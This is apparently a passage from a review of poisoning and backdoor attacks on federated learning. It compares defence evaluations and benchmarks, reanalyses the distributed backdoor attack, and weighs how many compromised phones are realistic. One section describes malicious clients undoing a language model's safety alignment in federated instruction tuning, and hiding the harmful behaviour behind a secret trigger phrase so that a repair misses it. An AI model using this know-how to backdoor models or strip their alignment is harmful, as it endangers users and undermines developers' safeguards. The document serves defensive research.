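**Easy datasets.** The 2023 paper reports that the attack by Fang and colleagues, with 20% of clients malicious, cut the accuracy of a model trained with trimmed mean from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST, and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. The 2025 paper puts the loss at less than 1% on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10. By either account, testing only on MNIST would have made trimmed mean appear to stop an attack that does serious damage on a harder task. Similarly, FedRecover came within about one point of full recovery on MNIST but remained 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 short on CIFAR-10.

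**Uniform data.** Even papers that use uneven data may use a mild form of it. A popular method from Fang and colleagues sorts clients into one group per class and gives each group extra examples of its class, but clients within a group still have very similar data. When Khan and colleagues tested trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack fell to 75% with the most uneven version of this split they tried and to 59% with their most uneven Dirichlet split. The original FLDetector experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used the grouped method.

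Uneven data could cancel FedRecover's benefit completely. In one Dirichlet split of Fashion-MNIST, with $\alpha = 0.3$, normal training reached 85.0%, the attack reduced this to 73.7%, and the recovered model scored 71.7%, which was worse than the poisoned model.

Single-step training needs many more rounds to converge, which gives an untargeted attacker more opportunities. FedRecover trained on MNIST this way for 2,000 rounds, and the attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. With well-tuned federated averaging, Khan and colleagues reached 98.7% in 50 rounds and lost only two points to the attack. The slow algorithm therefore caused most of the damage that FedRecover repaired.

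The evaluation of FedRecover also obscured a simpler alternative, which was to discard the old model and retrain on the honest clients alone. On FEMNIST, FedRecover worked very well when the server collected real updates every third round, which comes to about 85 of the 200 rounds. But ordinary training on the honest clients reached well over 81% accuracy in 85 rounds, close to the 82% from a full run, with about the same amount of communication as FedRecover.

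**Narrow settings.** Only 24% of the papers tested a defence in the cross-device setting, where the clients are many devices such as phones. FLDetector and FedRecover cannot easily work there, because both need a regular history from each client and a phone may take part only once. Storage is also an obstacle, since keeping every client's updates for the small MNIST model took about 200 GB over 1,000 rounds. A defence may also be less necessary with so many clients, since plain averaging withstood a small share of attackers when Khan and colleagues tested it on text from Stack Overflow.

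**Simple attacks.** The 2023 paper found that about 40% of the papers used only attacks that earlier work had shown to be weak, and more than 95% did not include the strongest attacks available. The choice matters even among strong attacks. In the most uneven Dirichlet split of Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean's accuracy fell to 51% under the later attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, eight points lower than under the attack by Fang and colleagues.

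FedRecover depends on the attack indirectly, through its detector. If the detector misses some attackers, they take part in the recovery and can poison it again. On FEMNIST, training with only honest clients reached 82%. Recovery reached 74% when the detector misclassified one in ten attackers and one in ten honest clients. When it misclassified half, recovery reached 59%, two points more than the poisoned model. Khan and colleagues chose these error rates, but the FLDetector retest suggests that the rates are not too pessimistic. FLDetector flagged nobody on FEMNIST, so it would never have prompted the server to begin a recovery.

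**Global averages.** Only 4% of the papers reported results for individual clients. With trimmed mean on FEMNIST, overall accuracy fell from 82% to 66% under attack, and most clients ended up below 66%. Overall accuracy can also hide differences between classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class except one. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% with the full, balanced dataset, but the average of the ten per-class accuracies was only 27%. High accuracy on the one large class had raised the overall figure and made the model look more robust than it was.

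FLDetector's evaluation avoided several of these faults. It used FEMNIST and uneven data, and it included established attacks and an adaptive one. The review usefully lists ways in which a test can be too easy, but a defence whose evaluation avoids most of them can still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried.

### Fifteen attacks and 17 defences in one setup

A shared benchmark is an obvious remedy if every paper chooses its own conditions. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built one called FLPoison. It runs 15 attacks against 17 defences, which do not include FLDetector. The tests use MNIST and CIFAR-10, with even and uneven data and with single-step and multi-step training, for a total of 2,040 settings.

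The table gives the average accuracy under eight model poisoning attacks with single-step training. The uneven data follow a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$. Divide-and-conquer is Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence.

| Defence | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71% | 47% | 57% | 51% |
| Krum | 70% | 46% | 66% | 44% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% | 63% | 56% |
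| FLAME | 94% | 55% | 75% | 52% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 95% | 66% | 75% | 52% |
| FLTrust | 95% | 88% | 75% | 69% |

With even data, three of the defences look excellent. With uneven data, Krum does worse than a plain average on both datasets, and only FLTrust holds up well. FLTrust's trusted dataset gives it an advantage over the others, especially as it came from the same distribution as the clients' data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when clients' data differ. Their result supports the complaint about uniform data and covers far more defences than Khan and colleagues could test.

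The two studies are harder to reconcile on MNIST. Khan and colleagues describe the dataset as intrinsically robust, but in the benchmark, the Min-Max attack reduced the defended models' average accuracy on uneven MNIST from 94% to 28% with single-step training. This was a much larger loss than on CIFAR-10 (63% to 50%). MNIST may therefore be easy to defend only under certain conditions, such as fast training on fairly even data.

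The effect of the training algorithm also depends on the attack. Untargeted attacks did more damage in single-step training, as the review would predict, but most backdoors were more effective in multi-step training because the attacker can embed the backdoor gradually before sending an update. Testing with slow, single-step training may therefore exaggerate the value of a defence against untargeted attacks and also make a backdoor defence look better than it is.

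The lowest accuracy for each defence is a better guide to security than the benchmark's average across defences, because an attacker who faces one known defence would choose whichever attack works best against it. The average makes even a simple attack such as random noise look strong. Across the defences and all four CIFAR-10 settings, random noise reduced accuracy from 71% to 50% on average, about as far as the attack by Fang and colleagues and much further than Min-Max, which left accuracy at 66%. But this average includes defences that have no protection against large random values.

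FLPoison also repeats two of the six faults by having every client take part in every round and reporting accuracy as a single figure for the whole test set. Its configuration of FoolsGold also caused errors on CIFAR-10, so it has no results there for a defence that came second to FLTrust on uneven MNIST with single-step training.

A benchmark's attacks exist before the next defence does, so none of them can take account of how that defence works. More datasets or better measures would not remove this further limit. The attack that evaded FLDetector needs FLDetector's own prediction formula and has no purpose against a server that makes no predictions. FLPoison does include an attack tailored to an aggregation rule, the one by Fang and colleagues, but it uses the version they designed for Krum. That attack is therefore not tailored to FLAME or FLTrust when FLPoison tests them.

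Researchers who have read the new paper can add a tailored attack, and FLPoison's modular software should make that easier, but they still have to invent the attack. Designers who know the benchmark's attacks in advance can also adjust a defence to pass without making it more resistant to new ones. The same applies to BackFed, a benchmark for backdoors.

### Poisoned instruction tuning

Nearly all of the surveyed experiments use image classification, but federated learning can also train language models. In instruction tuning, a model learns to follow requests from example requests and suitable answers. Developers also train it to refuse dangerous requests as part of its safety alignment. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ye and colleagues studied what happens when some clients try to undo that alignment.

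The malicious clients replace their training examples with unaligned ones, which a program can generate without human work, and then train as usual. The attack significantly weakened the shared model's safety alignment, and the server had difficulty telling malicious clients from honest ones by comparing their models. FLDetector would probably not help, because these clients calculate their updates from a fixed dataset, which produces the kind of consistency it looks for. Measuring ordinary accuracy may not reveal the problem either, since a model can still answer harmless questions well after it has stopped refusing harmful ones.

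Ye and colleagues therefore repair the model after training and leave the clients alone. The server uses a language model to generate aligned examples and fine-tunes the shared model on them before release. In their experiments, this remedied the damage. The method resembles the second stage of *Hammer and Anvil*, but the server does not need to collect clean data, which was one of the main obstacles for that defence.

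The repair should work best when the harmful behaviour is general, because almost any dangerous request among the generated examples will then bring it out, so training can correct it. An attacker who expected the repair could make the model comply with dangerous requests only when they contain a secret phrase, which the generated examples would be unlikely to include. Fine-tuning alone also rarely removed triggered behaviour in the *Hammer and Anvil* experiments on images. Later attacks on federated language models, such as the 2026 one based on graph representation learning, also aim to avoid detection during training.

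## The distributed backdoor attack: a standard test that was misread

Researchers often test new defences against the distributed backdoor attack, in which several malicious clients each plant one piece of a trigger. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, reported that it was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack by one client with the whole trigger. Other researchers repeated this claim for six years. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, then showed that most of the advantage came from using more attackers.

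### One trigger in four pieces

In the usual version, the trigger is four short white bars near the top-left corner of a picture. Each of four malicious clients adds one of the bars to some of its training pictures and relabels them, for example as "bird". No client trains on a picture with all four bars, yet the finished model classifies such pictures as "bird".

Xie and colleagues tried one schedule in which the attackers took part in every round and another in which each attacker sent a single boosted update, one after another. With the second schedule on MNIST, the distributed attack's backdoor still worked 89% of the time 50 rounds later, compared with 21% for a lone attacker. With the first schedule, the distributed attack also got past defences that stopped the lone attacker. Against FoolsGold on MNIST, it succeeded 91.55% of the time by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the lone attacker.

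The attack became a standard test because it exploits how federated learning spreads training over many clients, and because it seemed to defeat defences that worked against simpler backdoors. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) repeats the claim that splitting an attack across clients makes it more successful and stealthier. *FedGraM* (2025), which proposes a defence, also describes the attack as harder to detect, and *BackDFL* includes it as a built-in attack.

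### Four attackers against one

The 2020 comparison changed two things at once, because the split attack divided the trigger and also used four attackers instead of one. Xie and colleagues kept the total number of altered pixels about equal, so each of the four attackers altered about a quarter as many pixels per picture. But the four attackers together poisoned about four times as many pictures and sent four times as many malicious updates. In a round with ten equally weighted clients, four attackers supply 40% of the average, compared with 10% for one.

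The original paper's figures show the effect. On MNIST, FoolsGold gave the four attackers a combined weight of 3.98 and the lone attacker a weight of 1.00. The paper suggests that the four attackers' larger total explains why the split attack got through.

An appendix comes closer to a fair test by letting the lone attacker inject four times, with a quarter of the poisoned examples each time. The split attack then did better on loan records and MNIST, but worse on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image dataset. Xie and colleagues thought this comparison was unfair to the split attack, since each of its clients attacked only once. They also noted that several clients could share the full trigger, but did not compare that attack with theirs.

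Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 primary studies of coordinated backdoors, none of which compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the full one. They also looked at 15 papers that used the distributed backdoor attack to test a defence or as a baseline for a new attack. Four did not report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight did not report whether those clients took part in every round or only when the server selected them. None tested whether a single piece of the trigger worked on its own.

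### The missing comparison

Lian and colleagues filled the gap with 875 training runs, 20 of which failed to finish. Most used 100 clients with uneven data, of which the server picked ten at random in each round and averaged their updates. The central comparison has three attacks:

- one attacker with the full trigger
- four attackers, each with the full trigger
- four attackers, each with one piece

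The runs are paired, so the clients, their data and the order of selection are the same for all three attacks. The difference in results between the first two attacks is therefore the effect of adding attackers, and the difference between the last two is the effect of splitting.

The next table gives average attack success rates, in per cent, for one network on CIFAR-10. The attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds with only honest clients. In the last two rows, the four bars are moved to the corners of the picture.

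| Attack | At the end of the attack | 100 honest rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, full trigger | 51.5 | 17.2 |
| Four attackers, full trigger | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| Four attackers, one piece each | 86.4 | 43.6 |
| Four attackers, full trigger in corners | 85.7 | 55.5 |
| Four attackers, one corner piece each | 92.7 | 72.1 |

The second row shows that the three extra attackers produced the whole 35-point gain in success. Someone who saw only the first and third rows would conclude that splitting had produced it.

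The same pattern held elsewhere. Adding attackers raised success in every repetition of all 30 combinations of settings and measurement times, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest gain came from using 14 attackers; with four, the average gain was at most 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both attacks had the same opportunity for tuning.

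That condition matters because splitting the trigger at first appeared to lower the attack's success by up to 56 points on small convolutional networks. But Lian and colleagues had set the length of the attackers' local training to suit the full trigger. With more local training, the split attack matched or slightly beat the full trigger on these networks.

They also repeated the schedule of single boosted updates on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, the split attack was 8.5 points ahead of a lone attacker who injected once, which reproduces the advantage reported in 2020. But four attackers with the full trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that lone attacker. One attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four and finished about 7 points ahead of the split attack. In the 2020 appendix, the lone attacker also did better on CIFAR-10 when allowed four injections.

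### Where the pieces are

Whether splitting the trigger helps depends on where the attacker puts the pieces. In the original layout, the pieces are bars only a few pixels apart, and on CIFAR-10 the split backdoor faded faster than the full one. With the bars in the four corners of the image, it faded more slowly than the full one. The corner split also beat the full trigger in every repetition on a second network, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and on traffic signs.

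This contradicts Xie and colleagues, who found that trigger pieces in the four corners worked badly. They suggested that convolutional networks, which process small areas of a picture at a time, could not connect pieces so far apart. Their test used single boosted updates, while the newer one used unboosted updates over 200 rounds. The longer attack may give a network more time to learn each corner separately. Corner pieces also worked badly on the small networks of Lian and colleagues, scoring about 63 points below the full trigger, but nobody retested those networks with longer local training.

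Clients can also use overlapping pieces of the trigger. When each client used two of the four bars in the compact layout, the backdoor on CIFAR-10 lasted about as long as one planted with the full trigger, with half as many altered pixels.

### What a defender should measure

Lian and colleagues tested every combination of the four pieces and found no model that needed them all, although descriptions of the attack often suggest that the pieces do nothing until they are combined. The best single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate in models trained on pieces, and 19% in models that four attackers had trained with the full trigger. If the full trigger worked on 90% of pictures, the best piece would typically work on about 77% in the first kind of model and 17% in the second.

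A split attack therefore plants several triggers, and a defence tested only on the full one could miss the others. An attacker might then need just one small bar, which is harder to notice. To test this, Lian and colleagues tried to repair backdoored CIFAR-10 models with 100 clean images. Fine-tuning had almost no effect, whether or not they first removed parts of the network that clean images barely activate.

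A third method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes the model give one particular answer, then trains the model to ignore that pattern. It reduced the full trigger's success to between 12% and 58%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Single pieces also became much less effective. No model showed the feared failure, in which a piece still works at least half the time after the full trigger has fallen below 20%. On one network, however, the best piece still worked 23% of the time after the repair, slightly more often than the full trigger at 19%.

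The layout made a larger difference. With the pieces in the corners, the split backdoor still worked 58.4% of the time after Neural Cleanse, compared with 35.4% for the full trigger in the same positions. By the 50% mark used in *Hammer and Anvil*, Neural Cleanse would count as a success against the full trigger but a failure against the split one.

Splitting the trigger did not help the attack evade filters during training. On CIFAR-10, MultiKrum, FLAME and FLTrust held the split attack to between 3.0% and 8.8%, and the full trigger to between 9.4% and 27.7%. A defence that stops the split attack may therefore still be vulnerable if the same clients use the full trigger. These runs used the compact layout, so they do not show how well the filters handle corner pieces.

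### How long a backdoor lasts

A backdoor's success while the attackers are still active does not show how long it will last. Lian and colleagues define persistence as the success rate a given number of rounds after the last malicious update, with only honest updates in between. Twelve of their 19 studies did not report it. Persistence matters because an attacker may be unable to choose when the server releases the model. In the threat model of *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026), the attacker does not know the release date, and the backdoor must still work when the model is released.

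The backdoor that is strongest when an attack ends may not last the longest. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), continuous poisoning produced a strong backdoor whose success rate settled below 25% within 53 honest rounds, while the backdoor from sparse poisoning took 250 rounds to settle below that level. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) optimises the trigger during training. Its backdoor still worked more than 1,000 rounds after the malicious clients left, even though the server used FLAME.

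More attackers can also make a backdoor appear more durable. The attack in *Beyond Traditional Threats* gives 14 clients different combinations of four pieces of the trigger. In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, after 100 honest rounds, this attack was 9.1 points ahead of one in which 14 clients each used the full trigger. That full-trigger attack was 58.2 points ahead of a single attacker.

### Random selection in BackFed

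A year earlier, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had found in *BackFed* that the distributed attack was weaker than its reputation suggested. Their benchmark runs 14 attacks and 17 defences under one protocol. The attacker controls 10% of clients but can act only when the server happens to select them, which is more realistic for phones than assuming guaranteed participation. The attack lasts 300 rounds, and training then continues for another 300.

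With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, a fixed trigger worked 58.2% of the time and a split one 37.8%. On FEMNIST the figures were 65.2% and 0.2%. Dao and colleagues attribute the split trigger's lower success to a loss of synchrony, because the clients holding its different pieces rarely take part together. When they restored the original participation conditions, the split attack became stronger and lasted longer.

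Synchrony is probably only part of the explanation. Lian and colleagues also had all four attackers take part in every round. With the compact layout on CIFAR-10, the split attack then matched the full trigger at first but was 6 to 8 points behind after 100 honest rounds. In *BackFed*, both attacks control the same share of clients, so the split attack also lacks the advantage in numbers it had in 2020. The near-zero result on FEMNIST may also be partly due to the small convolutional network used in that test, the type on which split triggers often failed without longer local training.

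*BackFed* measures persistence by counting the rounds after the attack in which the success rate stays above 50%. On CIFAR-10 this gives 263 rounds for the fixed trigger and none for the split one. But the split trigger's success rate never exceeded 46.1%, so its score of zero reflects a weak backdoor and does not measure how quickly it faded.

Client selection also changed how well defences worked. With Krum on CIFAR-10, the fixed trigger succeeded 5.1% of the time when the server selected attackers at random over many rounds. When all the attackers sent boosted updates in a single round, it succeeded 75.8% of the time, because Krum favours updates that lie close together.

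Dao and colleagues also found errors in the code behind earlier results. Most attacks added the trigger after the software had rescaled the picture, although a real attacker can only alter the picture itself. The code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real picture could have, and correcting this made the attack much less effective. Neurotoxin's evaluation used the same poisoned data for training and testing.

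### A checklist and its limits

Lian and colleagues propose that papers on backdoors involving several clients should report:

- how many attackers there were, how many took part in each round and how much poisoning they did
- how the same attackers performed with the full trigger in the same layout
- where the pieces were and how long the attackers trained locally
- how often single pieces and combinations of pieces worked
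- attack success and ordinary accuracy after a period of honest training
- results for strong single-client attacks, and for each repetition as well as the average
- for a defence, how many malicious updates it accepted and whether any piece still worked

Testing the pieces takes little computation, because four pieces have only 15 combinations and the finished model only has to classify more pictures. The matched comparison takes more, because it needs new training runs. The checklist does not require an attack designed for the particular defence.

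The evidence covers patch triggers in image classification, and the main comparisons used plain averaging. Each setting had five repetitions, too few for conventional statistical significance even when all five agreed. Lian and colleagues added the corner tests after seeing their main results and describe them as exploratory. Moving the bars to the corners changed both their distance from one another and their distance from the edge, so it is unclear which change helped the attack.

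Patches may also be a poor guide to the triggers that real attackers would use. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) edited photographs so that people appeared to wear sunglasses, and trained a model to misclassify hair colour when the sunglasses were present. This backdoor achieved high success rates against trimmed mean, MultiKrum and FLAME, and the researchers warn that testing only with artificial patches can make defences look stronger than they are. It is not obvious how several clients would split a natural trigger such as sunglasses between them, and the effect of doing so remains untested.

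## Phone keyboards at scale: how much poisoning a deployed system faces

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker controlled between 5% and almost half of the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of its clients would take 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues use this figure to argue that worst-case tests give a misleading picture of deployed systems. They accept that an attacker may know the defence and plan around it, but they think the attacker could control only a tiny share of the phones. In their experiments, such an attacker usually did little harm.

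Researchers usually justify assuming a fully informed attacker on the grounds that secrets tend to leak. This does not justify assuming that the attacker can control any number of clients, because adding each phone takes money or effort.

### What a hijacked phone costs

To send arbitrary updates, an attacker has to break into the phone's operating system. Shejwalkar and colleagues list three ways to do this at scale: buying phones for about $25 each and disabling their protections, renting a network of hijacked phones, or exploiting a popular app to get into its users' phones. At $25 each, 250 million phones (25% of a billion) would cost $6.25 billion, and 100,000 phones (0.01%) would cost $2.5 million.

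The attacker must then evade malware scanners and Google's checks for tampered devices, and may need engineers to keep up with changes to the app. A team with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach more than 10% of its phones, but could probably also control the server, and then no aggregation rule would help.

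"Back to the Drawing Board" estimates that at most 0.01% of clients could send poisoned updates and at most 0.1% could train on poisoned data, which an attacker can arrange without breaking into the phone's software. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop, rather than from a count of hijacked phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they probably knew more than outsiders about how a production system runs, but outsiders cannot easily check the estimates.

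### The two attackers they consider practical

An untargeted attacker chooses whether to poison data or updates, whether to obtain the global model, and whether to poison once or repeatedly. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of the eight possible combinations practical.

The first attacker poisons the data on its clients once, before training starts, and never sees the global model. A phone makes its suggestions with one model and trains another, so the attacker cannot use the keyboard to learn about the model being trained. The attacker therefore has no basis for adjusting the poisoned data from round to round.

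The second attacker breaks into the phones and sends poisoned updates whenever the server selects one of them. This access also lets it see the global model. The remaining combinations are impossible or pointless. For example, an attacker who has broken into enough phones to follow the global model has no reason to limit itself to poisoning data.

Both attackers know the aggregation rule, but they see honest data only from their own clients. The data poisoner relabels examples, either by a fixed scheme or by giving each example the label to which its own model assigns the lowest probability. It also chooses how many relabelled examples to use, because using more makes the update more harmful but also increases its norm.

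The other attacker trains the global model to increase its error, then scales the resulting update to the size that does the most damage under the server's rule. If the server uses norm bounding, the attacker knows the limit and sends an update of exactly that length. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that these adaptive attacks do more damage than earlier ones.

### Results with plain averaging

The experiments used FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a collection of shopping histories. For FEMNIST, Shejwalkar and colleagues split each of 3,400 writers' data into ten parts to make 34,000 clients. The server selected 50 of these per round. The table gives the accuracies reported in the paper's introduction, in per cent.

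| Dataset | Clients | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% poison their updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper contradicts itself on FEMNIST. In its results section, accuracy falls from 82.3% by about 5 percentage points with poisoned data and 2 with poisoned updates. The percentages of malicious clients are also hard to interpret for the smaller federations, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. The simulation presumably made each selected client malicious with that probability.

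Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, because the server often selects no malicious client at all. This conclusion is generous by their own standard, since they argue elsewhere in the paper that a fall of 3 to 7 points from 85% would matter to a commercial service, and the table includes two losses of 9 to 10 points.

The way they measured accuracy also favours plain averaging. An attacker facing a plain average can multiply its update by an enormous factor, such as $10^{20}$, and one such update ruins the model and prevents further learning. The FEMNIST server received 50 updates in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 in total. If each is malicious with a probability of 0.01%, the chance of at least one is

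$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{25{,}000} \approx 0.92 .$$

Most runs should therefore have ended with a useless model. The reported accuracy is much higher because it is the model's best in any round. It measures how far training had got before the first malicious update arrived, which would happen after about 200 rounds on average. Reporting the best round assumes that the provider notices the collapse and goes back to an earlier version. That is reasonable for a total collapse, but the attackers would still be there when training resumed.

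Selecting few clients per round also protected the model. A malicious client appears in 0.5% of rounds with 50 clients each, but would appear in 39% of rounds with 5,000, the upper end of what production systems use. Training with a plain average would then rarely make much progress. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that selecting more clients per round made this attack more harmful.

### Norm bounding and costlier rules

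The evidence for norm bounding is better, because limiting the length of each update removes the danger from a single huge one. Within the practical limits, norm bounding, MultiKrum and trimmed mean all kept the loss of accuracy to 1 percentage point or less. In most settings this was still true when 1% of clients were malicious, which is 100 times the practical limit for poisoned updates. With 10% malicious clients on FEMNIST, trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding, even though only trimmed mean has a proof of robustness.

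Norm bounding also requires much less computation. The server calculates one length per update, whereas MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients. With additional cryptography, the server can enforce a length limit on encrypted updates. Some alternatives reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In the CIFAR-10 comparison that included the certified defences, Krum reached 46.9%, about 40 points below norm bounding.

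In a longer test, Shejwalkar and colleagues let 0.1% of clients send poisoned updates for 5,000 rounds. MultiKrum and trimmed mean were unaffected, while norm bounding lost up to 5 percentage points. This fits how norm bounding works, since it shortens malicious updates but never discards them. The difference might matter to a provider that trains a model continuously.

Another simple defence is to limit how many examples each client may use. In the main data-poisoning tests, a malicious client trained on 20,000 or 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest client had about 20 to 50. When malicious clients could use at most 100 times the honest average, the attack had almost no effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. The limit should be easy to enforce because the client's software can count the examples, and a data poisoner does not alter that software. An attacker who controls the software could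 ignore the limit.

For hospitals and banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning by individual patients or customers. It had no effect even on a plain average, because honest records greatly outnumbered the poisoned ones. They ruled out poisoned updates without an experiment, arguing that the organisations have contracts and professionally maintained software.

### Next-word prediction on Stack Overflow

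Khan and colleagues ran a test closer to a phone keyboard. They trained a model to predict the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of its 342,477 users was a client. The server selected 50 clients per round for 1,500 rounds and combined their updates by plain averaging. The test used the attack by Fang and colleagues.

The attack did serious damage when 20% of clients, more than 68,000 users, were malicious. It did none when few enough clients were malicious, but the paper gives the limit as 5% (about 17,000 users) in one passage and 2% (about 6,800) in another. Even 2% is 200 times the share of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues thought could send poisoned updates.

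The attack was likely too mild for a plain average, which would explain this result. Fang and colleagues designed it to get past rules such as Krum and trimmed mean, which requires restraint that is unnecessary against a plain average. Random selection cannot explain the result, because when 2% of clients are malicious, a round of 50 contains one malicious client on average, and about 64% of rounds contain at least one.

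The server also used Adam, an optimisation method that divides each parameter's change by a measure of how large its recent changes have been, so a single huge update can move the model only a limited distance. The test therefore shows that this attack fails at a small scale, but it does not show that a plain average is safe from every attacker with 2% of the clients.

### Random selection and unequal phones

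In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to backdoors. They object that many papers guarantee the attackers a place in every round or in several consecutive rounds. In their example, the server selects 10 of 100 clients per round. They calculate that an attacker would need to compromise 71 clients to have a 99% chance of at least four being selected in a round.

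That figure is correct if the ten selections are independent, so that the server could select the same client twice. A server that selects ten different clients has a slightly less variable mix. With $K$ compromised clients, the probability is

$$P(\text{at least } 4) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{3} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{100-K}{10-i}}{\binom{100}{10}} ,$$

which is 98.9% for $K = 68$ and 99.1% for $K = 69$. The attacker therefore needs 69. If four malicious clients per round on average were enough, 40 would do.

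Their second example is less persuasive. A given client has a 10% chance of being selected in each round, so its chance of being selected in five given consecutive rounds is one in 100,000. But an attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients needs only one of them to be selected in each round. The chance of at least one being selected is 67% for a single round and 13% for all five.

Chen and colleagues gave the attacker 1% to 10% of the clients, selected these clients at random like the others, and did not let them boost their updates. They also combined three kinds of heterogeneity. Clients had different mixes of classes, slower devices did less training, and updates from devices with poor connections sometimes failed to arrive. The server used plain averaging with no defence. They tested six backdoor attacks on pictures, news articles, film reviews, shopping histories and hospital records,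 although not every attack could run on every kind of data.

Most papers report a backdoor's success rate for the last round only, so if the rate alternates between 90% and 10%, the result depends on when training stops. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the success rate over the last 10% of rounds and measured how much it varied.

In the idealised setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the more realistic one, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data:

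- On the hospital records, a backdoor aimed at rare inputs worked consistently, but the distributed backdoor, model replacement and Neurotoxin did not.
- On the shopping histories, the distributed backdoor succeeded at one particular share of attackers, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point.
- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates.

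The backdoor's success often fluctuated from round to round, and adding attackers did not always increase it. An attacker who cannot predict when the provider will release the model would find such a backdoor unreliable. But the provider could not rely on the fluctuations for protection, since a version released at the wrong moment would contain a working backdoor.

The realistic and idealised settings, as the paper defines them, differ only in heterogeneity, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of random selection. Chen and colleagues omit many details of the attacks, including the triggers and the share of data each attacker poisoned. Some of the weaker results may reflect poor tuning, which has distorted the results of other evaluations. The federation of 100 clients is far smaller than a phone keyboard's.

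### Backdoors on rare inputs

The 2022 study covers only untargeted attacks, and its conclusions may not apply to backdoors. An untargeted attacker has to outweigh honest clients on the ordinary inputs they train on in every round. A backdoor can use inputs that almost no honest client has, so honest updates rarely correct it.

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* summarises an earlier dispute over whether anyone could really backdoor federated learning. Sun and colleagues found in 2019 that backdoors were much less successful when attackers were few and appeared at random, especially under a tight norm limit. Hongyi Wang and colleagues replied in 2020, in a paper subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning", that success remained high for rare cases, such as aeroplanes of an unusual colour or a particular sentence. Both findings can be true, because a norm limit restricts how far each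 attacker can move the model, and honest clients move it back less when the input is rare.

Shejwalkar and colleagues concede part of this point in an appendix, noting that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, although it has no effect as an untargeted attack even on an unprotected system. The hospital-record result in the 2026 study also fits, since the only attack that remained reliable there targeted rare inputs.

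Older backdoor attacks choose the update that works best immediately, and honest clients then gradually overwrite it. The attack in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* anticipates this by simulating the next $k$ rounds, with the attacker's own data standing in for the other clients' data. It chooses the malicious model $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big( L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_i) + L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_i) \Big).$$

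Here $\theta_i$ is the simulated global model after $i$ rounds, which depends on what the attacker sent at the start. The two losses measure this model's errors on triggered and ordinary examples. The attacker can therefore put the backdoor into parts of the model that other clients are less likely to change.

In the main test, 100 of 20,000 updates were malicious, all sent at random points in the first 500 rounds, and the server used norm bounding. The backdoor reached 100% success faster than an older attack. At the end of training, long after the last malicious update, it still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the older attack.

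The attack also did better than the older one when tested with the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues on a next-word model trained on posts by 2,000 Reddit users. When the attacker took part in 50 rounds in a row, the average success rate from the first attack onwards was 29%, compared with 12% for the older attack. On a real keyboard, such a backdoor could attach an advertisement to a common phrase.

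In the main test, 0.5% of updates were malicious, 50 times the 0.01% limit proposed for phones. The result shows that a backdoor can persist after a small number of attacks despite norm bounding, but nobody in this exchange has shown that one survives when only 0.01% of updates are malicious.

### Fake phones

The cost argument assumes that each malicious client is a real phone. An attacker might instead imitate phones with emulators or virtual machines. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes two attacks that rely on such fake clients, MPAF and PoisonedFL. Both need only the global models the server sends out.

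In MPAF, the attacker picks an inaccurate model $w'$ and has every fake client send

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

which pulls the global model $w_t$ towards $w'$ in every round. PoisonedFL keeps its malicious updates pointing in a consistent direction throughout training so that they add up instead of cancelling out.

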